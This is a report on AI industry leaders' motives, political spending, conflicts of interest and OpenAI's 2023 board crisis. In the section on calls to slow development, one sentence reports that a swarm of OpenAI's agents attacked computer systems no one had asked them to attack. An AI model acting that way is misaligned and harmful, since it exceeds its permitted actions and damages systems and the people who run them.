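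The Brockmans' retreat came after intense public criticism, and the network became more cautious too. Sledge found that only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes the same analysis, notes that Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through new Delaware companies. A watchdog alleges that this breaks disclosure rules, and the network did not respond to The Intercept's request for comment. In October, Altman said AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

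Meta set up its own committees to support state candidates who favor AI, and The New York Times reported in February 2026 that the company planned to spend $65 million. Zuckerberg decides how Meta spends its money, but all of its shareholders bear the cost, and his share, with about 13.5% of the stock, is less than $9 million. The spending is therefore better evidence about Meta's commercial interests than about his beliefs.

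In August 2024, Musk publicly supported SB 1047, a California bill that would have put safety duties on large AI developers, including his own company. He also spent roughly $290 million on that year's elections, mostly to help Donald Trump, whose party had promised to repeal President Biden's order on AI safety. Musk had many other reasons to support Trump, from immigration to federal contracts, and they evidently outweighed his concern about AI risk.

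### The calls for a slower pace

Amodei published his essay on September 12, 2026. *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026) reports that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind soon agreed that AI development should slow. Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind: AI was speeding up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that no one had asked them to attack.

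The one step Anthropic promised to take by itself was to give outside evaluators access like that of employees. Amodei's other steps need agreement among companies or governments. Mowshowitz concluded from Anthropic's prospectus in October that the company would not slow down alone and that its business plan relied on AI improving AI. *AI: Pacing 2.0* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Amodei later proposed a legal "speed limit" on that process and that Anthropic already runs a 14-day version of the limit.

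The 14-day limit is better evidence of sincerity than the essay, because Anthropic accepted it while competitors were free to ignore it. The sacrifice is still small. Anthropic earned $16.8 billion in the third quarter, or about $2.6 billion every two weeks, but delaying a new model forfeits only part of that because existing models keep selling.

Almost anyone can support a call for everyone to slow down at little risk. The leading company can hope to keep its lead, those behind can hope to catch up, and if the others refuse, nobody has to do anything. Altman's support also fit poorly with the funding that Brockman, his company's president, gave to opponents of stricter regulation, although news of Brockman's retreat came less than three weeks later.

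David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump on AI, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture happens when companies shape rules to protect themselves from competitors. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 he told the companies to slow down on their own and let product liability discipline them. He told CBS News that fear of AI was "becoming a panic". Axios reported that he also called Amodei's November plan regulatory capture.

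If Anthropic wanted to keep small competitors out, it would be expected to favor rules that burden them. Amodei answered Sacks in 2025 by pointing to SB 53, a California safety law that Anthropic had supported and that exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. This is a good reply for SB 53 but a weaker one for national rules that would make a company pass tests or wait before using its strongest models. Anthropic can withstand such delays more easily than a company that is close to catching up, and the delays would partly lock in every company's current position.

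Some people on the left share Sacks's worry. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, wants regulation but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to write it. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described a related pattern, in which Baptists and bootleggers both supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays, the Baptists for moral reasons and the bootleggers because the laws closed their competitors. Anthropic could have both moral and commercial motives. Legislators can judge a rule by whom it protects and whom it burdens without first deciding which motive drives Amodei.

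### Critics who see an ideology or an empire

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who once co-led Google's AI ethics team, and the philosopher Émile Torres think that the leaders who fear AGI and those who celebrate it both treat it as the most important thing in history. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), they trace the race to build AGI to a group of overlapping movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. They argue that these movements inherited ideas from eugenics and use the promise of a technological utopia to justify neglecting harm to people today. Gebru and Torres would rather see engineers build limited systems that they can test for a defined purpose.

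In *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL*, James Hughes and Eli Sennesh (2023) objected to an earlier version of this argument. They think it groups people with very different politics and treats a shared intellectual ancestor as proof of a shared aim. The 2026 elections support part of this objection, because AI leaders spent millions against each other, which a common ideology doesn't predict. But the argument is right that these leaders share one assumption. From Altman's first email to Amodei's essay, they have argued that someone will build the technology anyway, which gives each of them a reason to take part.

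The journalist Karen Hao compares AI companies to colonial empires in *Empire of AI* (2025). She argues that they take other people's data and creative work, depend on badly paid workers in poorer countries, use large amounts of land and water, and justify it all as a mission for humanity. The comparison can apply even if the leaders are sincere, because many colonizers also believed in their missions. Defenders can reply that ChatGPT's customers, unlike colonial subjects, choose to take part and can stop. That reply works for users but is weaker for writers whose work was used in training and for people who live beside a data center. Hao also had to correct a figure for one data center's water use that was about a thousand times too high. The error weakened her environmental case but has little bearing on the leaders' motives.

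### Why motives are mixed, and when they matter

Anyone who stays in charge of a leading AI company has had to raise billions of dollars. People who thought this was wrong, or who wouldn't compromise with investors, mostly left or never started. Those who remain tend to hold beliefs that allow their companies to grow. Quartz, for example, read Amodei's January essay as both a warning and a "positioning statement" for Anthropic. Leaders also don't always know their own motives. Brockman and Sutskever realized only after weeks of negotiation how much the prospect of money had influenced them.

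Adam Smith observed in 1776 that we get our dinner from the baker's self-interest, not his kindness. That works because customers can go elsewhere and a court can punish a baker who poisons them. Motives matter more when nobody can correct a bad decision, so they matter a great deal at SpaceX, whose public shareholders can't remove Musk. They matter somewhat less at OpenAI and Anthropic, where other bodies choose most or all of the directors and might use that power. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026) quotes Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, who said the trial between Musk and OpenAI was a reminder that AI's future depends on "a remarkably small group of powerful tech figures and their personal rivalries".

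Even an accurate account of someone's motives may become outdated. In less than two years, Musk went from opposing one-person control of AI to seeking a majority stake, and Brockman dropped half of a $50 million promise within about a year. Any safeguard that relies on a leader's good intentions has to hold up when those intentions change or when a successor with untested intentions takes over.

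## How leaders' other businesses create conflicts of interest

An executive has a conflict of interest when a decision they make for one company can also make them richer or poorer through another. The conflict exists even if they behave perfectly. AI companies now buy so many things, from electricity to data, that the people who run them often own part of a business that sells one of them.

### How value moves from one company to another

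Nora, a hypothetical executive, runs company A and owns 2% of it. She also owns 40% of company B, which makes cooling equipment. A buys equipment it needs from B for $400 million, though it would cost $300 million on the open market. The extra $100 million is a loss for A's shareholders and a gain for B's. Nora's share of the loss is $2 million and her share of the gain is $40 million, so she gains $38 million overall, while A's other owners lose $98 million.

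If a person owns a fraction *a* of the buyer and *b* of the seller, then

personal gain = (*b* − *a*) × overpayment

Nora profits from any overpayment as long as she owns a larger fraction of B than of A. If she owned the same fraction of each, she would gain nothing from a high price. She might still want the deal to save B from bankruptcy, a motive the formula leaves out.

Investments can have a larger effect, at least on paper. If A pays $10 million for 1% of B, the price implies that all of B is worth $1 billion and Nora's stake is worth $400 million, even if nobody else would pay half as much. She can borrow against her stake at that valuation or cite it to the next investor.

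Companies try to limit such conflicts through disclosure, recusal, independent review and fair pricing. Disclosure means Nora tells the board about her stake in B. A listed American company must also publish most dealings above $120,000 with its directors, senior executives, large shareholders and their close relatives. Recusal means she stays out of the decision, but this does little good if she has already proposed the deal and chosen the seller, or if the people who decide owe her their jobs.

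In an independent review, directors with no stake in B negotiate for A, ideally with their own lawyers and bankers and the power to refuse. They need a fair price to compare the offer with, which is easy to find for trucks but very hard to find for a company that has never sold its main product.

### Altman's stake in Helion

Sam Altman became chairman of Helion Energy in 2015 and invested $375 million in it in 2021. Helion hopes to make electricity from nuclear fusion but has never sold any. In May 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI, Altman confirmed under oath that he owned about a third of Helion, according to the technology news site GeekWire. Financial disclosures in the case valued that stake at about $1.65 billion in late 2025, and all his stakes in companies that do business with OpenAI at more than $2 billion.

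The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2026 that Altman had proposed that OpenAI invest about $500 million in Helion. The deal would have valued Helion at roughly $35 billion, more than six times its previous value. Less than two months later, other investors put in $465 million at a valuation of $15.5 billion, according to *Nuclear startup Helion hits $15.5 billion valuation in latest funding round* (Mathur, 2026), which does not list OpenAI among the investors.

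As a rough estimate from these figures, $500 million at the higher valuation would have bought OpenAI about 1.4% of Helion, a stake worth about $220 million at the June price. OpenAI would have overpaid by about $280 million, and Altman's share of Helion's gain would have been about $85 million. On paper, the value of his own stake would have risen from $1.65 billion to more than $10 billion, compared with about $4.6 billion at the June price.

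The June price may not be exactly right either. Thrive Capital, which led the round, is also a large investor in OpenAI and may have wanted the two companies to work together. But a buyer has a strong incentive to seek a low price, and Thrive's price was less than half the price in the reported proposal.

Altman testified that he had consistently recused himself from OpenAI's dealings with Helion. Asked what this covered, he said "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms." That leaves out the earlier stages, when someone suggests a partner and a price. Altman suggested both, if the Journal's account is correct. The Journal also reported that some employees avoided an internal chat channel about the investment because they feared their comments might end up in court. The board can't get much independent review from staff who are afraid to write down their doubts.

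Sam Altman left Helion's board in March 2026 while OpenAI and Helion explored working together. This ended his duties as a director, but he still had his shares when he testified two months later. He said OpenAI had never bought power from Helion. A 2024 agreement allowed it to do so, and he knew of another agreement in March 2026 but not its details. Helion's spokesperson said he had recused himself from a potential deal.

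### Reddit, Stoke Space and Brockman's shares

Altman also had a large stake in Reddit when OpenAI agreed to pay for its data. The stake was about 8.7%, according to Reddit's 2024 prospectus. OpenAI disclosed his holding when it announced the partnership and said that its chief operating officer had led the work and its independent directors had approved it. At the trial, Musk's lawyer asked Altman about his part in negotiating the $200 million deal. Altman replied that the deal came out of mediation, under threat of legal action, and that the board had asked him to take part because he knew the most about it.

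A board can reasonably decide that it needs a conflicted person's knowledge, but the usual precaution is to let that person explain the facts and have somebody else negotiate. The Wall Street Journal reported that in 2025 Altman approached the rocket maker Stoke Space about working with OpenAI on data centers in space. He is an investor in Stoke through his family office.

When a chief executive steps aside from a decision, it often passes to close colleagues. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, disclosed at the trial that he owns stakes in two startups that Altman backs and a percentage of Altman's family fund. Mathur names both men as backers of Helion. Brockman may therefore gain from some of the same deals as Altman, and he could hardly review them independently.

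### Why owning no shares can sharpen the conflict

Altman has no shares of his own in OpenAI, so *a* in the formula is zero. If OpenAI overpaid a company he had invested in, he would bear none of the cost as an owner.

Brockman's stake of almost $30 billion is about 3.5% of OpenAI at its $852 billion valuation. If Altman owned as much, the $280 million overpayment would cost him about $10 million, far less than the $85 million he would gain through Helion. Owning shares would discourage a bad deal more if the deal did wider damage to OpenAI. If a power supplier OpenAI relied on failed to deliver and OpenAI's value fell by $10 billion as a result, an owner of 3.5% would lose $350 million.

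Because Altman owns no shares in OpenAI, he can delay a product without lowering his own wealth, but his outside investments matter more. OpenAI could ask him to sell the investments that overlap with its business, or refuse to deal with those companies. A blind trust, in which someone else manages the assets without telling the owner, would do little for his Helion stake, because he would know the trust held the shares and few people could buy a third of the company.

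### The inquiries in Congress and the states

On May 8, 2026, during the trial, James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Altman. His letter (House Oversight Committee, 2026) described an investigation into whether executives use nonprofits' capital to inflate the value of companies they own stakes in. Comer requested OpenAI's conflict-of-interest policies since 2015, all documents about the audit committee that reviews its executives' conflicts, and a briefing from a responsible officer by May 22. The Decoder's *Sam Altman's personal investments face political scrutiny ahead of OpenAI's planned IPO* incorrectly describes this as a demand that Altman testify.

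Comer relied on press reports and trial disclosures, and presented no new evidence. OpenAI is also no longer just a charity that spends donations. The Foundation owns 26% of it, so the Foundation would bear about $73 million of a $280 million overpayment, and other shareholders would bear the rest.

The Republican attorneys general of Florida, Montana, Nebraska, Iowa, West Virginia and Louisiana asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to examine the same deals. They argued that index funds would have to buy OpenAI's shares soon after a listing, so state pension funds and small savers would pay for any self-dealing whether or not they had chosen to invest. Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, defended Altman in court as "transparent" and emphasized that Altman had recused himself from the Helion discussions.

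Politics may have influenced the timing. Musk was asking the court to remove Altman from OpenAI, and his complaint included the same accusation of self-dealing over Helion (Wieder, *Oversight chair seeks information from OpenAI's Sam Altman about potential financial conflicts*). Musk had also been one of the Republicans' largest donors in 2024. None of this shows that he arranged the inquiries, and the questions would be reasonable whoever asked them. Republicans have not treated Helion itself as suspect. Stenlund (2026), in *USA går in med miljarder i Sam Altmans kärnfusionsbolag*, reports that in October the Trump administration planned to invest $175 million in the company, and that some of its other investors have ties to the president.

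Neither the committee nor the SEC appears to have published any findings. The jury rejected Musk's suit because he filed it too late, so it did not decide whether Altman had used OpenAI to enrich himself. OpenAI's postponed listing has made the attorneys general's request less urgent. A separate subpoena from several states in June concerned users' safety, according to ABC News' *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm as IPO looms* (2026).

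### Musk on both sides of the table

Investors who helped Musk buy Twitter in 2022 now own stock in SpaceX, his rocket company. They got it through two mergers between companies he controlled.

In March 2025 Musk's AI company, xAI, bought X, formerly Twitter. He announced a price of $45 billion, or $33 billion after subtracting X's debts, and valued xAI at $80 billion. Both companies were private, so neither had a public share price to check these values against. The fund manager Fidelity had marked down its X shares by more than two-thirds, although the Financial Times reported that month that some investors valued the company at $44 billion. Press reports at the time said that one bank advised both sides and that Musk did not ask xAI's investors for their approval.

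SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, and Musk signed the announcement. xAI's shareholders received 0.1433 SpaceX shares for each of theirs, and the deal valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion, according to Reuters' *SpaceX acquires xAI in record-setting deal* (2026). The two valuations came from unnamed people familiar with the deal, according to Bloomberg's *Musk's SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026), rather than from a published report by independent directors. Each company had its own law firm, according to Berg's *Gibson Dunn, Sullivan & Cromwell Lead SpaceX, XAI Merger* (2026), but Musk controlled both of the companies instructing them.

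Musk's stake in SpaceX would have offset most of his gain from a high price for xAI. Forbes estimated that he owned about 42% of SpaceX and 49% of xAI before the deal. xAI's shareholders received a fifth of the combined company. If xAI was really worth $150 billion, that fifth was worth $230 billion, so they gained $80 billion at the expense of SpaceX's shareholders. Musk would have gained 49% of that $80 billion through xAI and lost 42% of it through SpaceX, for a net gain of $5.6 billion. SpaceX's other shareholders would have lost about $46 billion, mostly to xAI's other shareholders.

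The rescue of xAI was probably worth more to Musk than the price. SpaceX was earning about $8 billion a year, while xAI had to keep raising money. One xAI investor told IFR, a capital markets magazine, that the company was "all of a sudden going to have a lot of access to capital." Directors who did not answer to Musk might have offered less, or suggested a supply contract instead of a purchase, though Musk could argue that SpaceX needed xAI for its plan to put data centers in orbit.

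Doubts about xAI's value surfaced soon afterwards. Staff left, and Musk said the company needed rebuilding. Before the June listing, investors complained in a letter that SpaceX had not discussed testing xAI's assets for a fall in value, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions*. SpaceX had acknowledged that combining businesses is complex and costly. Demand for its shares was still strong, which suggests that most buyers either accepted the purchase of xAI or cared more about SpaceX's rocket and satellite businesses.

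### Tesla's money and Valor's leases

Tesla, in which Musk owns a smaller share than he did in xAI, also invested in xAI. In November 2025 its shareholders held a nonbinding vote on whether the board should authorize an investment. More votes were for than against, but the measure failed because Tesla counts abstentions as votes against. Tesla invested about $2 billion in January 2026 and said it did so on the same market terms as other investors. Its stake became about 19 million SpaceX shares, according to the news site ChainCatcher. SpaceX listed well above its merger valuation, so Tesla's shareholders seem to have gained from the investment.

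SpaceX has bought a lot from Tesla too, including $697 million worth of large batteries in 2024 and 2025 and $131 million worth of Cybertrucks at list price. That means SpaceX paid no more per truck than a stranger would, although a buyer of more than a thousand trucks might expect a discount. The price doesn't explain why SpaceX wanted the trucks. According to an analysis cited by techyes (2026), without SpaceX's purchases, registrations of the slow-selling truck would probably have fallen from the year before.

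Directors can have conflicts too. xAI's subsidiaries owe more than $20 billion on leases of AI equipment from Valor Equity Partners, according to The Star's *SpaceX reveals Musk company links* (2026). Valor's founder, Antonio Gracias, sits on SpaceX's board, though SpaceX does not count him as independent. Bloomberg's *Gracias’ Valor Stands to Pocket Billions From SpaceX IPO* (2026) reported that his funds hold 4% of SpaceX's stock, the largest disclosed stake after Musk's. If SpaceX overpaid on the leases by $1 billion, those funds would lose $40 million as shareholders, while Valor and its partners in the leases would collect the extra $1 billion. No public evidence shows that the leases are overpriced.

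Tully (2026) found in an amended filing that SpaceX also set aside 5% of the shares in its offering, or about $3.75 billion of the $75 billion sale. These shares were for employees and others, who could include business contacts and executives' friends and families. The recipients paid the same price as other buyers, but they were sure of getting shares when many people wanted them, which can be a valuable favor.

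Shareholders have sued over some of these arrangements. In June 2024 a group of Tesla investors accused Musk in a Delaware court of starting xAI as a competitor and diverting Tesla's staff and chips to it. Musk had said Tesla had nowhere to turn the chips on. No ruling against him on these claims is publicly known. The D&O Diary, a blog on directors' liability, called the SpaceX merger a "fiduciary stress test", but SpaceX's Texas rules now make it very difficult to sue over the merger.

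### How Delaware courts review a deal with a controller

Delaware judges use the entire fairness standard when a controlling shareholder was on both sides of a deal and the company skipped the safeguards against that conflict of interest. The defendants must then prove that the deal was fair in process and price. Judges ask who proposed the deal and when, who negotiated it, what the directors knew and how they approved it. They also hear expert testimony on what the assets were worth.

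Musk won such a trial over Tesla's 2016 agreement to buy SolarCity, a solar energy company that his cousins ran, for about $2.6 billion in stock. He was chairman of both companies and owned about 22% of each, so by the formula he stood to gain almost nothing from a high price. But SolarCity was short of cash, and its failure would have hurt him and his family. Tesla formed no independent committee. In 2022 the judge found that Musk had involved himself too much in the process, but that Tesla had paid a fair price, and the state's Supreme Court agreed the next year. The other directors had already settled for $60 million, without admitting fault.

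Delaware rewrote the rules in March 2025, weeks after The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta was considering moving its legal home elsewhere.

| Question | Before the amendments | Since the amendments |
|---|---|---|
| What fully protects a deal with a controller? | Approval by an independent committee and by a majority of unaffiliated shareholders' votes | Either one is enough |
| What if the controller is buying out all the other shareholders? | Both | Both |
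| Who counts as a controller without a majority of the votes? | Anyone who controls the company in practice | Only someone with at least a third of the votes and matching power over management, or the right to elect most directors |
| Are a listed company's directors independent? | Judges looked closely at friendships and business ties | Judges presume so if the board found them independent, unless a plaintiff has strong specific facts |

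The narrower definition of a controller would have helped Musk in the suit over his 2018 Tesla pay, where the trial judge treated him as a controller although he had only about 22% of the votes. Supporters of the amendments said companies needed predictable rules and might otherwise leave Delaware. Critics replied that a controller who chooses the directors can usually find two who will approve a deal, so the shareholders' vote is the more valuable protection. That criticism seems right for a company like Meta, where one man's votes elect the whole board. Delaware's Supreme Court upheld the amendments in early 2026.

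Delaware's conflict-of-interest rules have little bearing on Musk's latest mergers, because SpaceX and Tesla are now Texas companies and xAI was incorporated in Nevada. The rules matter more at Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Alphabet. Altman isn't a controlling shareholder of OpenAI, so informed approval by directors with no interest in Helion would normally protect a deal between the two companies. To be informed, the directors would have to know the important facts about his stake in Helion and his part in the negotiations.

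### Family ties and side businesses at the other companies

At Anthropic, Daniela Amodei chairs the board that supervises her brother Dario, the chief executive. This creates a conflict of interest because a chair helps decide what the directors discuss, including the chief executive's pay and performance, and few people would find it easy to propose dismissing a brother. The directors whom the trust elects can limit this problem by meeting without either sibling. Neither sibling gains if Anthropic overpays someone else, because both have nearly all their wealth in the company.

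Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, is married to Holden Karnofsky, who works at the company on preparing for AI risks. Lichtenberg reports that her disclosed holding includes about 264,500 options and stock units that belong to him. They were worth at most $22 million at the offer price, about a thousandth of her own stake, so the money hardly matters. His job may matter more, because colleagues who disagree with him about safety know he is married to the president.

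Dario Amodei still votes about 4.6 million shares that he has given to charitable funds, under proxies that Rijo describes as irrevocable. The shares were worth about $380 million at the offer price. He can't take back the gift, but he keeps the votes even if the funds' interests come to differ from his.

Meta's published dealings with Mark Zuckerberg are mostly about security and travel. The company pays him $14 million a year for his family's security and charters a plane that he owns. Because he owns 13.5% of Meta, he indirectly bears about $1.9 million of the security allowance himself. A larger conflict arose in 2016, when a committee of directors negotiated with him over a plan to issue non-voting stock, which Facebook later dropped. Court filings showed that one member, Marc Andreessen, texted Zuckerberg during the talks with advice on how to win over the others. A committee can't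 bargain well if one of its members is coaching the other side. Facebook said the committee had followed a thorough and fair process, and the case ended before trial, so no judge ruled on the messages.

Google invested $3.9 million in the genetic testing company 23andMe in 2007. Anne Wojcicki, a co-founder of 23andMe, had just married Google co-founder Sergey Brin, who had lent her company $2.6 million. 23andMe repaid him as part of the same financing. Google disclosed the loan and the marriage, so shareholders could judge the deal, and the investment was tiny for Google even then.

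Liang Wenfeng controls both DeepSeek and High-Flyer, the hedge fund that financed it. DeepSeek had no outside investors until June 2026. It now has dozens, who could lose money if it overpaid High-Flyer for staff or computing power. As a private company, DeepSeek doesn't have to publish what the two businesses charge each other.

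## Why OpenAI's board could dismiss Sam Altman but not keep him out

Rules on conflicts of interest work only if directors can find out the facts and act on them. In November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors decided they couldn't trust what Sam Altman, the chief executive, was telling them, and dismissed him. Four days later he had his job back, and three of the four were leaving the board.

OpenAI was then a nonprofit that controlled a commercial subsidiary, so the directors needed nobody's consent to replace the chief executive. Altman sat on the board, as did Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and the board's chair, and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist. The other three directors didn't work for the company: Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer website Quora; Helen Toner, who studied AI policy at Georgetown University; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur.

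### The complaints before the vote

Sutskever had considered replacing Altman for at least a year, according to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, a partial record of his sworn answers to lawyers in October 2025. He had held back because most of the board seemed friendly to Altman. Then several directors left, which made four votes against Altman possible.

After Sutskever described his concerns to the three outside directors, they asked him for screenshots. He sent them a 52-page memo that opened by accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", and he wrote a similar one about Brockman. He used a disappearing email because he feared a leak. He didn't send the memo to Altman, who he thought would find a way to make the discussions "disappear".

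The directors had their own complaints about Altman. Toner testified that the board learned of ChatGPT's November 2022 launch from social media, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). Altman said in 2024 that he had discussed release plans with the board, and that ChatGPT was a low-key preview of a model that outsiders could already use. Toner also said in 2024 that Altman hadn't told the board he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund. OpenAI replied that he had held it temporarily and had no financial interest in it.

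The most serious complaint was about safety approvals. Elon Musk's lawyer later contended that Altman released the model GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told colleagues that it didn't need one. Sutskever devoted a section of his memo to the same episode, accusing Altman of lying to Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, about what another executive, Jason Kwon, thought of sending the model to the company's deployment safety board.

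### Five days in November

The directors dismissed Altman on Friday, November 17, and removed Brockman from the board. The only reason they gave publicly was that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them, and they offered no examples. They hadn't consulted OpenAI's largest investors (Fortune, 2023). Brockman resigned as president that day, and Murati became interim chief executive.

Over the weekend, executives told the directors that OpenAI would collapse without Altman, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. By Sutskever's account, Toner replied that letting it collapse could be consistent with the mission. He also described a call with Dario and Daniela Amodei about a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and lead the combined company. He didn't know which side had suggested it. He opposed the idea, and the talks ended almost at once because Anthropic saw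 practical obstacles.

Murati tried to bring Altman back. The directors replaced her on Sunday night with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. Within hours Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI group at Microsoft. On Monday, employees circulated a letter in which they threatened to follow the two men unless the directors resigned and reinstated them. They wrote that Microsoft had promised jobs to all OpenAI employees. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees eventually signed, including Sutskever. He testified in 2026 that he had wanted to save the company from destruction.

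Many employees also had money at stake. The investment firm Thrive Capital had been preparing to buy some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. At that price, an employee who owned 0.01% of the company had stock worth about $8.6 million, which would have been worth very little if OpenAI had collapsed. Sutskever testified that he wasn't worried about his own stock, but few of the others who signed have been questioned under oath about theirs.

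The two sides reached a deal late on Tuesday, November 21. Altman returned as chief executive but not as a director. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined D'Angelo, who kept his seat on the board. In a message to staff that OpenAI published, Altman thanked Microsoft's leaders, who "were ready to welcome all of us" if he couldn't return, and noted that OpenAI hadn't lost a single employee.

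In the deal, the departing directors won an outside review and kept Altman and Brockman off the board at first. But most of the people who had challenged Altman were gone. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that she worried the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

### How strong the evidence on candor is

In September 2022, more than a year before the dismissal, Murati sent Altman feedback that "constant panic" about projects and people was producing "chaos and churn", The Standard reported. This is one of the most useful documents because she wrote it to him privately and had no lawsuit to win. The quoted remarks criticize how he managed the company but don't accuse him of lying.

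Sutskever's 52-page memo also dates from the time, but it is weaker evidence than its length suggests. He testified that most or all of its screenshots came from Murati. She was also his source for the claim that the startup investor Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behavior, which she had heard from another executive. Sutskever didn't check with that executive, and when a lawyer asked why he hadn't spoken to other people named in the memo, he said, "It didn't occur to me." Y Combinator's co-founder Paul Graham has denied that it fired Altman, saying it asked him to choose between Y Combinator and OpenAI.

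Sutskever conceded that he didn't know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety board, or whether Altman had opposed sending it there. He hadn't spoken to Kwon. He said the experience had taught him "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". He did have firsthand knowledge of one of his complaints, that Altman had told him and another researcher conflicting things about how the company would be run. A manager might do that to deceive people, or because he dislikes disappointing them.

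At the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit, the jury heard from the people who had worked most closely with Altman. Murati said in a recorded deposition that he said "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Asked whether she had thought he was honest by the autumn of 2023, she paused for a long time and answered, "Not always." McCauley said, "we had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us." Toner described a pattern of behavior involving his honesty and his resistance to oversight, with "no one single cause".

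Musk's lawyer counted eight witnesses, including Musk, who had said that Altman misled or lied to people. The number of witnesses matters less than how independent their accounts were. Suppose one person's account is three times as likely if Altman misled people as if he didn't. Eight such accounts, if independent, would multiply the odds that he misled people by 3⁸, or about 6,600. If seven of the eight witnesses were only repeating the first, the odds would only triple. The actual evidence is somewhere in between, because Sutskever relied heavily on Murati, but Toner and McCauley could describe from their own experience what Altman had told the board.

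Several witnesses also had reasons to favor one side. Murati and Sutskever now run their own AI companies. Shivon Zilis, a former director who testified that the board was extremely concerned about not hearing of ChatGPT's release, works for a Musk company. Toner had published an article in October 2023 that praised Anthropic and criticized OpenAI, and Sutskever had told Altman that he supported her leaving the board. But Sutskever's other interests make his testimony more believable. He still owned a stake in OpenAI and thought the company was probably paying his lawyers, so he had little to gain by damaging its chief executive.

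In April 2026 The New Yorker published an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, who had interviewed more than a hundred people and spoken to Altman repeatedly. They obtained Sutskever's memos and others by Amodei, who had worked at OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic. Some former directors saw the documents as proof that Altman couldn't be trusted with humanity's future, according to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026). But in WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI*, Marantz said they had found "not one smoking gun" but an accumulation of smaller episodes.

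Those episodes vary in seriousness. Colleagues recalled Altman claiming to be a champion table tennis player, which he said was probably a joke. The reporters also described a plan, discussed in OpenAI's early years, to offer advanced AI to competing governments. Some employees threatened to resign over it. OpenAI said the plan was one of many ideas and never went ahead. The investigation draws on many more sources than the board had, but some are competitors or anonymous, so readers can't fully judge their motives.

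Altman denied at the trial that he was dishonest, saying, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). Farrow said Altman had been more reflective in their interviews, acknowledging some past problems and describing himself as a people pleaser. OpenAI's lead lawyer called the Musk team's approach "character assassination". Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI official, testified that Altman had always seemed honest in their dealings. Taylor, who had become the board's chair, also defended him.

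Achiam and Taylor work with Altman and have an interest in OpenAI's reputation, but their experience still counts. A person can be honest with some colleagues and misleading with others, which is roughly what Murati described. There is strong evidence that several senior people who dealt with Altman directly had stopped trusting him by late 2023, but weaker evidence that he meant to deceive them in any particular episode. Sutskever's evidence about GPT-4 Turbo was secondhand, and no court has decided what happened.

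### The law firm's review

In December 2023 a committee of Taylor and Summers hired the law firm WilmerHale to examine the dismissal. The firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary a few paragraphs long and put Altman back on the board.

WilmerHale found "a breakdown in trust" between Altman and the directors. It concluded that they had acted within their broad discretion, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". Boards often dismiss chief executives for conduct that doesn't mandate removal, so this conclusion doesn't establish that he was honest. The firm also found that the board's public statement accurately described the directors' reasons, which means they believed he hadn't been candid. The firm's summary doesn't address whether they were right.

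According to the firm, the directors did not act out of concern about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. Shear had said much the same in public during the crisis. This account and the testimony about safety reviews could both be true, though they seem to conflict. The directors may have doubted that Altman would tell them if a product was dangerous, without thinking that any particular product was. McCauley testified that they were worried about oversight at a time when the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher".

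WilmerHale was more critical of how the directors dismissed Altman. They had acted quickly, without holding a full inquiry, warning important partners or giving him a chance to respond. Sutskever agreed that the process was "rushed", and blamed the board's inexperience.

OpenAI has never published the full findings, the interviews or the documents behind them, so outsiders can't tell which allegations the lawyers checked or whether they thought Altman had lied about any of them. Taylor and Summers had joined the board in the deal that brought Altman back, and a damning report would have forced them to consider dismissing him again, though Sutskever said he knew of no reason to doubt their independence. An executive can lose the directors' trust without doing anything a law firm would call misconduct, so a short summary could be accurate and still leave out what an investor or employee would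 most want to know.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk sued OpenAI, Altman, Brockman and Microsoft in federal court in 2024. He claimed that his early donations had created a charitable trust, which required OpenAI to use them for a charitable purpose, and that Altman and Brockman had breached it by turning OpenAI into a business. He also claimed that they had unjustly enriched themselves and that Microsoft had helped OpenAI breach the trust.

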